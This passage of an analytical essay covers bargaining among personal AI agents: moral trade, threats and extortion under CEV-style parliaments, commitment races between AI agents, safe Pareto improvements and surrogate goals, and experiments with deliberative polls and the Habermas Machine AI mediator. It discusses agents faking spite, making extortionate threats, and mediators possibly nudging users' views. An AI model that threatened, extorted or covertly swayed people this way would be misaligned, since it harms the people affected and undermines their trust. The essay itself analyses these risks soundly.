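Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that the same people can reach different deals depending on when they bargain. Someone may care intensely about living comfortably and only slightly about anything beyond that. While they are poor, a small share of future wealth would give them most of what they want. Once they are rich, they already live comfortably, and each further gain is worth about as much to them as the one before.

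For example, suppose Cara and Dan are dividing 100 units of future resources. Cara's first unit gives her a comfortable life, worth 100 to her, and each further unit is worth 1. Dan wants to create as many happy lives as possible, and every unit is worth 1 to him. If they bargain now, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Cara 1 unit and Dan 99. A second unit would raise Cara's utility by only 1%, from 100 to 101, and lower Dan's by slightly more than 1%.

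If they wait until each has already secured one unit, Cara's comfort is no longer at stake. They split the remaining 98 equally and finish with 50 units each. Dan loses almost half of the total by waiting, even though their values haven't changed. Maximizing an equal-weight sum of these utilities would give Cara the first unit at either date, and any division of the rest would give the same sum.

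Waiting to bargain gives people time to form reflective values, but their wealth and power may change in the meantime. An early bargain might protect people who would later become weak, as with Christiano's Alice and Bob, but it would commit them before they had worked out what they wanted. One compromise would be to agree early about how to share power and decide later how to use it, provided the agreement could still be enforced by then.

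### When a bargain would match an equal-weight benchmark

Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains also has the largest sum. In the original units, his solution maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain over the disagreement point. It therefore agrees with an equal-weight sum when everyone gains the same amount. When Ana can secure 0.6 alone, she gains about 0.27 from the deal and Ben gains 0.49, so the bargain gives her utility about 1.8 times the weight of his. An equal-weight sum would do the same if she cared 1.8 times as much.

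The weights are equal only when the gains are equal. So when people face a trade-off like Ana and Ben's, a Nash bargain matches the benchmark only if the benchmark's choice would give everyone the same gain over having no deal. Comparing different people's gains requires a common unit, which bargaining theory doesn't supply.

Money can make the benchmark much easier to match. If an extra pound is worth the same to everyone and people can pay one another freely, total utility depends on whether the truck takes the better route, not on the size of the fee, so any efficient deal matches the benchmark. Small bargains between neighbours with similar incomes come close to meeting these conditions, but a bargain between a rich firm and a poor family doesn't, because an extra pound is worth more to the family.

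Where money can't solve the problem, the most direct remedy is to change what people would have without a deal. Kıbrıs describes a result about dividing several goods between two people whose agents may lie about their preferences. For many bargaining rules, the possible outcomes include those an ideal market would produce if both people started with equal shares. Equal starting shares would therefore protect Ben from Ana's power, but they wouldn't give more to whichever of them cared more.

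The parties must also be able to reach an efficient deal, which is most likely when they are few, when they can verify one another's claims or accept a posted price, and when a court can enforce the deal against the strongest of them. And the utilities must be the ones people would have on reflection. Bargaining over a fee for using a single street could come close to meeting these conditions. They are much harder to meet when billions of people are dividing up the distant future, because some could secure far more than others without a deal, and there may be no court that can enforce a deal against the most powerful.

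## Models of moral trade and of threats

Most of the deals so far concern what people want for themselves, such as quiet streets and lower costs. People also care about animals, strangers and the distant future. These concerns allow more trades, because one person can often help another's cause without giving up much of their own. They also make people more vulnerable to threats, since anyone who knows what a person cares about can threaten to harm it.

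### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient, but he gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul makes a small sacrifice and gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

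Ord calls this *moral trade*, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. This kind of compromise doesn't require values to converge. If Paul came to care about animals as much as Victoria does, he would give up meat anyway and she would have no reason to trade with him. Ord does mention one way the deal might bring their values closer. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things, so years of vegetarian dinners might make Paul more compassionate towards animals.

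People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two original donations together to help their own cause only as much as $500 would. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam, so each should prefer it if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for their cause.

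Some trades need chance. Say two friends each plan to spend Sunday working alone on their own charity project, which each values at 4. Working together on one project would be worth 10 to the friend who favours it and 3 to the other, so neither will agree to join the other's. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected value of 6.5, which is better than working alone.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria can't watch Paul eat, and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might think it right to break the deal in secret. Agents could help by checking receipts or holding a deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated. They would find it harder to establish what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which in this case is Victoria's confidence that Paul wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Paul's agent has seen his messages and shopping lists and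 may have a good idea whether he was, but Paul could lose the deal if it told her.

Someone could also start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop offering such payments if the offers do more harm than good overall. That limits the damage, although AI agents that search for every advantage might find this trick more often than people do.

### Futures that suit several views

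Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection will lead everyone to the same values, but are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want something like a familiar human life without its miseries, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the smaller group could have every other galaxy within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted, possibly even if the smaller group started with little power.

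This works because the two groups value different amounts of space. Other groups might value different places or times. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. One might want resources soon, to help people alive now, while another doesn't mind waiting.

The same resources can sometimes serve two views. If one person values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a *hybrid good*. If each person controls 50 of 100 star systems and they act separately, each gets 50 systems' worth of what they value. If the mixed society achieves 80% as much bliss as one designed only for bliss, and 80% as much wisdom as one designed only for wisdom, using all 100 systems for it gives each person 80 systems' worth. Both can gain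 whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100, though they may need to devote some systems to one value alone.

Reflecting before trading can make some deals impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. For example, two groups might agree to share their territory in case one half turns out to be barren. Once they know which half is barren, the group with the fertile half has no reason to sign. Agents that wait for their principals to finish reflecting would miss such deals.

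### Where trade runs out

Two sides gain less from trade when both want as much as possible of the same resource and each has a very specific best use for it. With enough technology, a being designed only for bliss might be a thousand times as blissful as a hybrid that also has room for wisdom. If a being designed only for wisdom were also at least a thousand times as wise as the hybrid, the two people should each keep their own 50 systems.

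Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. No single activity counts as worship of both gods, so Annie and Bob each have more to gain by trading with Claudia than with each other. Reflection that made people's values only partly converge could therefore make compromise harder. If Claudia also came to care mostly about worship, but of a third god, all three would have less to trade.

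How well altruists do in these trades also depends on how many other people want ever more resources, whether for an ideology, a collection of galaxies or endless copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still make up only about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies.

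### Beings with no agent at the table

The animals have no say in Victoria and Paul's deal. They benefit because Victoria happens to care about them and has something Paul wants. Future people are in the same position, as are digital minds if nobody gives them agents of their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly optimistic about such cases, because a minority that cares about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them better. If decent treatment cost 1% of the world's resources, a minority with 3% could cover it, but they couldn't if it cost 5%. The treatment of digital minds would then depend on how rich their sympathisers are, however many minds there are and however badly they suffer. Owners might even create miserable minds so that sympathisers would pay for better treatment, like the man who starts eating meat to be paid to stop.

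Arbital suggests that under CEV, even a small group that strongly opposes hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty. The group wouldn't have to offer anything in exchange for cooperation, since the AI would take the strength of their wishes into account. With bargaining agents, those wishes would count only to the extent that the group had something to offer.

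One remedy is to give hens or future people their own agents, but these agents could bargain only if their principals had property or rights. Bargaining can't decide what rights everyone starts with, so somebody would first have to grant the hens a right, such as a minimum amount of space, and decide whether their agent could sell it.

### A parliament that rewards cruelty

Bostrom proposed in 2009 that someone torn between moral theories could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Yudkowsky suggested using this idea in CEV to settle disagreements between people. In parliamentary CEV, each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want on reflection, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do.

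The delegates must negotiate as if chance will settle the vote, although it won't. In effect, each assumes that a randomly chosen person will become dictator if they can't agree. This protects minorities, because even a large majority must allow for the chance that someone else will win.

Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), argues that that version of CEV also gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Each heretic's delegate must act as if there is some chance of that punishment, so it will vote for any lesser punishment that seems better than taking the risk.

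Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave some figures. Say an ordinary person values a good future at 1 and an empty one at 0. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the good future is good, so its value is −100. With a randomly chosen dictator, an ordinary person's expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell, and everyone else does better by agreeing.

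A smaller group can still demand a lot. If only 0.5% of people wanted to create hell, an ordinary person's expected value would be 0.995 − 0.50, or 0.495. If half the future is worth half as much as all of it, ordinary people would give up about half of it to remove the danger.

The fanatics gain more power if they want something worse. If their hell had a value of −10,000, a 1% chance of it would lower an ordinary person's expected value to about −99. Everyone else would then accept a guaranteed punishment nearly as bad as the original hell.

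The problem can arise with only five people and no superintelligence. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a version in which one of the five is a sadist and the goods are cake and spanking. If the other four value cake at 1 and a spanking at −10, choosing a dictator at random gives each of them an expected value of 0.8 − 2, or −1.2. They would do better to let the sadist have all the cake in exchange for no spankings.

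Personal agents face much the same problem whenever a few people could do enormous harm if talks failed, even if the agents don't negotiate on the assumption that chance will pick a dictator. A group with a 1% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen could bargain like the 1% in Yudkowsky's example. Krier's scheme leaves it to the state to prevent this.

### Sincere spite and strategic threats

Yudkowsky's figures concern people who really want to create hell, rather than people who pretend to want it as a negotiating tactic. The two require different defences.

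In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a strategic threat, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She gains nothing from the cruelty, so if Bob's agent could convince her that he would never give in, she would have no reason to make the threat. A refusal wouldn't deter a sincere fanatic, who wants to do the harm anyway.

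Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed, although her proposal may look like a trade because he might prefer paying to seeing the animals suffer. By contrast, Paul leaves Victoria better off than she would have been without him.

It can be hard to tell sincere spite from a bluff. Parliamentary CEV would ignore pretended hatred if it worked as intended, because delegates represent what people would really want. Personal agents, however, could fake hatred on behalf of ordinary people. Reflection might remove some sincere hatred, as Yudkowsky thought it would remove Fred's wish to kill Steve. But Cederborg's fanatics act on a moral belief about what heretics deserve, and he assumes that their delegates represent them perfectly. Philosophers' predictions about whether such beliefs would survive reflection are among their least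 secure.

Even rare threats could do great damage if people carried them out. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and a given amount of resources could do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm would slightly outweigh the good from the other 99%, as in Yudkowsky's example. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with better values may be less willing to make threats. These people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

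### Why capable agents might still fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, has published a model of how even very capable agents could fail to avoid fights that leave both sides worse off. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents, also called Alice and Bob, who want the same resource.

In his model, much of the important activity happens before the talks begin, when each agent chooses a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if talks fail. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Alice and Bob can make binding commitments about their programs, such as never accepting less than half. They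 can also choose whether to learn what the other has committed to.

Once Alice and Bob know each other's programs, they make their demands. If Alice demands 50% of the resource and Bob demands 70%, they can't both be satisfied, so each does what they committed to do if they reached no deal, which might be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) why he might not. Alice knows that if Bob looks first, he probably intends to adapt to her demands, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more if he has looked. Bob could instead write a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's, but she would have a reason to demand more from that program too.

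Suppose Bob expects to get 30% if he looks first. He thinks that if he commits to demanding 60% without looking, there is a 70% chance that Alice's demand will leave room for his. Otherwise, he gets nothing. Committing blindly gets him 42% on average, so he does it. If Alice reasons the same way, they both demand 60% and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

They might avoid this if they thought so similarly that each could predict the other's choice from their own. DiGiovanni doubts that intelligence alone would make agents this similar. Even agents with the same general decision theory could have different evidence or notice different features of the situation. Past behaviour may not help them predict each other much either, because earlier negotiations may have had much lower stakes. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*,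 note that making agents' programs visible could help them avoid conflict, but could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

For these reasons, DiGiovanni argues that researchers shouldn't assume that capable agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to what the other side actually does. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable. His model also leaves out reputation and the choices of the people who build the agents, both of which could make blind commitments less attractive. Agents that negotiate every day would have a strong reason to avoid a reputation for starting conflicts.

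The model still adds something important to the bargaining theory in the previous section. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that deals can fail because people hide what a deal is worth to them. In DiGiovanni's model, nobody has such private information and every commitment is credible, but bargaining can still fail. Unbreakable contracts would let Victoria and Paul trust each other, but they would also let someone commit to an impossible demand.

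### Taking away the power to harm

The most obvious remedy for the cruel parliament is to change what happens if talks fail. Yudkowsky now rejects the random dictator as a starting point. But if delegates simply vote instead, the threat comes from Cederborg's indifferent 51% rather than from a hateful 1%.

Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore anyone's wishes about Steve unless those wishes express concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI taking them into account. The fanatics could then no longer use Steve's punishment as leverage, but Victoria could still make her deal with Paul because he would approve of it.

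The rule changes the AI's purpose. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to alter him so that he no longer does. An AI that follows the group's wishes would alter him, while an AI that gives each person a say over wishes about themselves would leave him alone. Most people would probably prefer the second AI if they might be Dave. But somebody has to decide which wishes are "about" a person. A neighbour who wants a tower that blocks Steve's light could say that the wish is about the tower rather than about Steve. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults, so it doesn't protect hens or newly created minds.

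Another proposal keeps the random dictator but allows delegates to vote only for Pareto improvements. Torture isn't an improvement for the person being tortured, so the fanatics can no longer threaten it. But Cederborg's objection to requiring everyone's consent applies here too, since the delegates would have no options left. The fanatics, for example, count any future in which heretics flourish as a loss, so the rule would let them veto it. One could disregard losses that consist only of resenting other people's happiness, but that again means deciding which wishes count.

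A third possibility is to ban threats and enforce the ban. This would help most against people like Alice, who make threats only because threats get them what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Anyone who expected to gain from making threats would have a reason to oppose it, and the most powerful might be able to ignore it.

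The law would also have to distinguish a threat from an offer, which depends on people's starting rights. Suppose the delivery firm tells the household, "Pay us or we'll drive down your street." If the household has a right to clean air, this is extortion. If the firm has a right to use the street, it is an ordinary offer. Even then, the household might object if the firm had no use for the route and planned to drive there only to be paid to stop. To apply the ban fairly, a court would need to know what the firm would have done if nobody could pay it. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust therefore arises in policing threats as well as in making trades.

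### Making failure less costly

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree to make conflict less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two agents who agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. They make the same demands as before, but nobody dies if talks fail.

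Another method is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than what its principal really values. Suppose Bob's agent came to care intensely about a worthless statue. Alice could then threaten the statue instead of the animals. If Bob's agent is as likely to give in as before, Alice loses nothing by switching, and if talks fail, she harms only the statue. This should work against a strategic threat, but not against a sincere fanatic who wants the animals to suffer and has no interest in the statue.

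*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to construct safe Pareto improvements for many situations. One example is a version of Chicken, in which each of two players can dare or swerve. Each would most like to dare while the other swerves, but the result is terrible if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this alone, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so both players could benefit if they used it and shared the gains.

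They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and settle according to what they wrote. The table gives the first player's result and then the second's.

| Choices | Original game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 out of the 8. Every new number is half the old one plus 2.5. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this preserves the order of the results and the relative sizes of the differences between them. The players should therefore make the same choices as before, and neither can end up worse off. The players don't remove all the harm from a double dare, because that would give each of them more reason to dare.

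In a simpler version without the third option, the players can bring in an outsider. They agree never to carry out a double dare. If both slips say "dare", they instead pay the outsider 24 in total and settle up so that each is as badly off as if they had carried it out. If the outsider thinks each player has a one-in-six chance of daring, this promise is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, so the players can sell it for up to that price and share the money.

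Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such bets can help in almost any situation that isn't zero-sum, as long as a suitable outsider will buy them. The proofs assume that people can transfer value without loss or limit, which is unrealistic for poor households and for harms that money can't repair.

Agents might still refuse a safe Pareto improvement. If failure becomes less harmful, the other side may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. An agent might also refuse in order to look aggressive, an obstacle listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. And there may be several improvements that benefit the parties to different extents, so they have to bargain over which to use. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each of several sizes, allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make choosing between them harder.

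DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove a more encouraging result for programs that can renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program, and each is then sure to get at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. But renegotiation can't guarantee more than that. If two agents are dividing a resource, the worst efficient outcome for either may be that the other gets all of it. In that case, the guarantee is that failed talks will be no worse than complete surrender, which is valuable when the alternative is war but does little to ensure fairness.

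Early decisions could also make these methods unavailable. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, for safety reasons. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

Safe Pareto improvements can prevent much destruction, but the ones DiGiovanni recommends deliberately preserve each side's bargaining power. If Alice could extort half of Bob's resources by threatening animals, then under such an improvement she can still extort half by threatening a statue instead. The animals are safer, but Bob is no closer to the share he would get under a benchmark that ignored threats.

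## Experiments with people who deliberate, with and without AI mediators

Researchers can observe people who spend an hour or a weekend learning about an issue and discussing it, but no experiment can run for thousands of years. Participants may change their values, change their factual beliefs, or accept a common text while still disagreeing. Most studies measure opinions on policies, which could change because of new values or new factual beliefs.

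### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. The organisers give a random sample of people time to reflect and then ask for their views. The method is a modest, practical counterpart to coherent extrapolated volition, which would predict people's reflective views.

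The organisers first interview the sample and send everyone briefing materials with arguments for and against each option. Participants then spend a weekend talking in small, randomly assigned groups and questioning panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. Moderators make sure everyone speaks and don't steer the group towards or away from agreement. At the end, participants answer the interview questions again.

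List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine such polls, covering thirteen issues, to test whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one line so that each person likes them less the farther they lie from that person's favourite in either direction. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line. In New Haven, Connecticut, 132 people ranked four options for sharing property-tax revenue among neighbouring towns, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The proportion whose rankings fitted one line rose from 52% before the discussions to 80% afterwards.

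Across the thirteen issues, it rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The whole increase came from the ten less prominent issues, where the average rise was 13 points. On the three prominent ones (an Australian republic, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport), it did not rise on average, perhaps because people had already thought about them. Participants' average score on factual questions rose by 22 points out of 100, and the rankings of those who knew most at the end moved closer to a single line than the rankings of those who knew least.

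Participants did not generally come to want the same thing. List and colleagues also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen participants would have the same favourite option, which rose on four issues and fell on nine. In one Texas poll about electricity, the leading option had 72% of first choices before the weekend and 35% afterwards, while the share of people whose rankings fitted on one line rose from 37% to 50%.

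Sometimes people's choices did converge. In the Australian poll, the share of participants who most wanted a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%. Most of the rankings were of policies, but in three of the Texas polls people also ranked broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality, which comes closer to measuring values. The goal with the most first choices changed in all three, but agreement on the top goal rose in only one.

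The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use the term *meta-consensus* for agreement about what a dispute involves. People who reach it accept one another's values as legitimate and factual beliefs as credible. They also agree on what the options are and how they relate, but can still choose differently.

List and colleagues explain how discussion could produce part of this. People discussing energy might notice that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas falls between them on both counts. They can now order the options from cheapest to cleanest. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first and coal last, while someone who cares most about bills does the reverse. Gas is a natural compromise, although neither person has changed their values.

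People could also produce this pattern without understanding the issue, by copying the rankings of politicians they like. The larger effect among well-informed participants counts against this, though a factual quiz only roughly measures how well people have thought about an issue. Meta-consensus is also quite demanding. Someone who objects to wind turbines because they spoil a sacred landscape doesn't see the choice as one between cost and pollution, and a group that agrees to frame it in those terms has left out what matters most to that person.

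### A weekend with political opponents

In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues organised a larger deliberative poll, America in One Room. It brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants' views on policy and their feelings towards the other side became much less polarized.

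According to Stanford News (2021), participants rated 49 proposals, and Republicans and Democrats began extremely far apart on 26 of them. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of those 26, and the change was significant on 19.

One of the largest changes was in Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries, which fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). Fishkin says this happened because many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, then learned that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If he is right, they changed their minds about facts and may have kept the values they arrived with, such as the belief that everyone should contribute and obey the law.

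Larry Diamond, another organiser, emphasises empathy. People learned how a policy would affect someone they had met, and came to see one another as human beings. That sounds more like a change in values, or at least in how much weight people gave to strangers. Policy ratings can't show how much each explanation contributed.

According to PolicyEd (2022), participants eventually gave up their more moderate views and went back to their old ones, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. Perhaps ordinary politics led them to abandon views they had reached through careful thought, or perhaps pleasant company had swayed them for a few days and they recovered their own judgment at home. A personal agent would have to decide whether to bargain for what its principal thought at the end of the weekend or for what they thought a year later.

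### When everyone already agrees

Discussion can also drive people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others were in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Here too, the researchers measured changes in political opinions, which could have come from new values or new factual beliefs.

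The results most likely differ from those of America in One Room because each group was like-minded. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a carbon tax and ten against it. Each supporter of the tax has heard a different five of the arguments in favour, but they have all heard the same two against. When seven supporters pool what they know, each can hear up to five new reasons to support the tax and none to oppose it. Their views can become more extreme even if they all respond sensibly to what they hear. People may also exaggerate their views a little to show that they are good members of the group.

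In a mixed group, opponents supply the missing arguments. Balanced briefings and expert panels can supply arguments that nobody in the group knows, and moderators can keep a few confident people from dominating. The two studies differed in all these ways, as well as in their participants and issues, so comparing them can't show how much each feature mattered.

Agreement within a group is therefore not good evidence that its members have reflected well. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold if they had unlimited information and reflection. These are close to people's reflective values. Discussion could lead people away from these attitudes by making everyone more alike, pushing a group towards an extreme, or letting some members dominate.

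An AI adviser could have either effect. If it mostly gave its principal more arguments for what they already believed, the two would resemble a very small Boulder or Colorado Springs group. If many people had such advisers, their country might become more divided even though each person had thought more about politics.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI *mediator*, a system that helps people who disagree reach agreement and represents none of them. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five.

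For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the best few.
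4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts.
6. The participants rank the revised drafts, then say whether they prefer the best of them to the original winner.

The first test was whether people would accept the statements. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator. The mediator had some training and would earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but their ratings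 showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply preferred whichever version came last, the researchers ran 50 more groups and showed them some revisions that ignored their criticisms. Participants ranked those lower than revisions that addressed the criticisms.

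The second test was whether people's opinions changed. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

In a comparison experiment, 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. But groups did seem to converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. Convergence may therefore depend on having a mediator, human or AI, who hears each person privately and proposes a common text.

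It is less clear how much people changed their views. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they first wrote. A likely explanation is that the statement often put a view they already held into better words, or added a qualification they were happy to accept.

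The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Its groups all discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
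| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so any new information came from other participants or the machine's statements. The researchers recorded positions on policies and acceptance of the statements, but did not measure factual beliefs or values separately.

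The model might have pushed people towards its own views, so the researchers checked whether groups moved further when more of its statements leaned one way. The estimated effect was in that direction but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one, which could matter if one system mediated for millions of people.

### What endorsement of a statement means

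People can endorse a group statement without agreeing with everything in it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some may accept it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". That would be closer to meta-consensus than to value convergence, but it could still be useful. A family divided over a care home, for instance, might decide more easily once everyone accepts the same account of what they disagree about.

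Critics object to making endorsement the goal, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most agreeable text may undermine the process it is supposed to help. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view about what deliberation is for. A common theme is that people should be able to trace how a system used their contributions and to challenge the result.

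The machine also keeps participants apart. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democracy. If Diamond is right that meeting opponents changed minds in America in One Room, private exchanges with a machine may remove an important source of change. But writing privately protects people from being shouted down or feeling pressure to conform.

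Some people may not want to take part in deliberation mediated by AI. In a survey of 1,850 Germans described by *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), respondents were less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were responding to the idea and didn't judge any actual AI statements. But if sceptics stay away, a mediated agreement will also leave out their views on everything else.

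AI can also improve political conversations. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) randomly gave one person in some online arguments an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The assisted people's partners rated the conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same. The researchers did not measure factual beliefs or acceptance of a common text, but greater tolerance of opponents is one part of meta-consensus.

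### Whether there is a collective will to find

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a collective will is indeterminate, so any summary of it, including a mediator's statement, is partly a construction, even if it looks like a discovery of what the group really thinks. Social choice theory shows that different voting rules can give different results from the same preferences. People's preferences also depend on how someone asks for them. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answer for their choices, and the two can produce different results, neither of which is obviously the real will of the people.

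Designers of an AI mediator can't avoid this kind of choice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to a rule that considered only the most dissenting participant. Suppose five people score two statements about the voting age out of 10:

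| | Three supporters | Two opponents | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it to 16 everywhere | 9 each | 2 each | 31 | 2 |
| Try it first in local elections | 6 each | 5 each | 28 | 5 |

A rule that adds up the scores picks the first statement, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Both rules use everyone's opinions accurately. Someone could publish either statement as "what the group thinks", and a reader who saw only that one would not know the other had been a serious contender.

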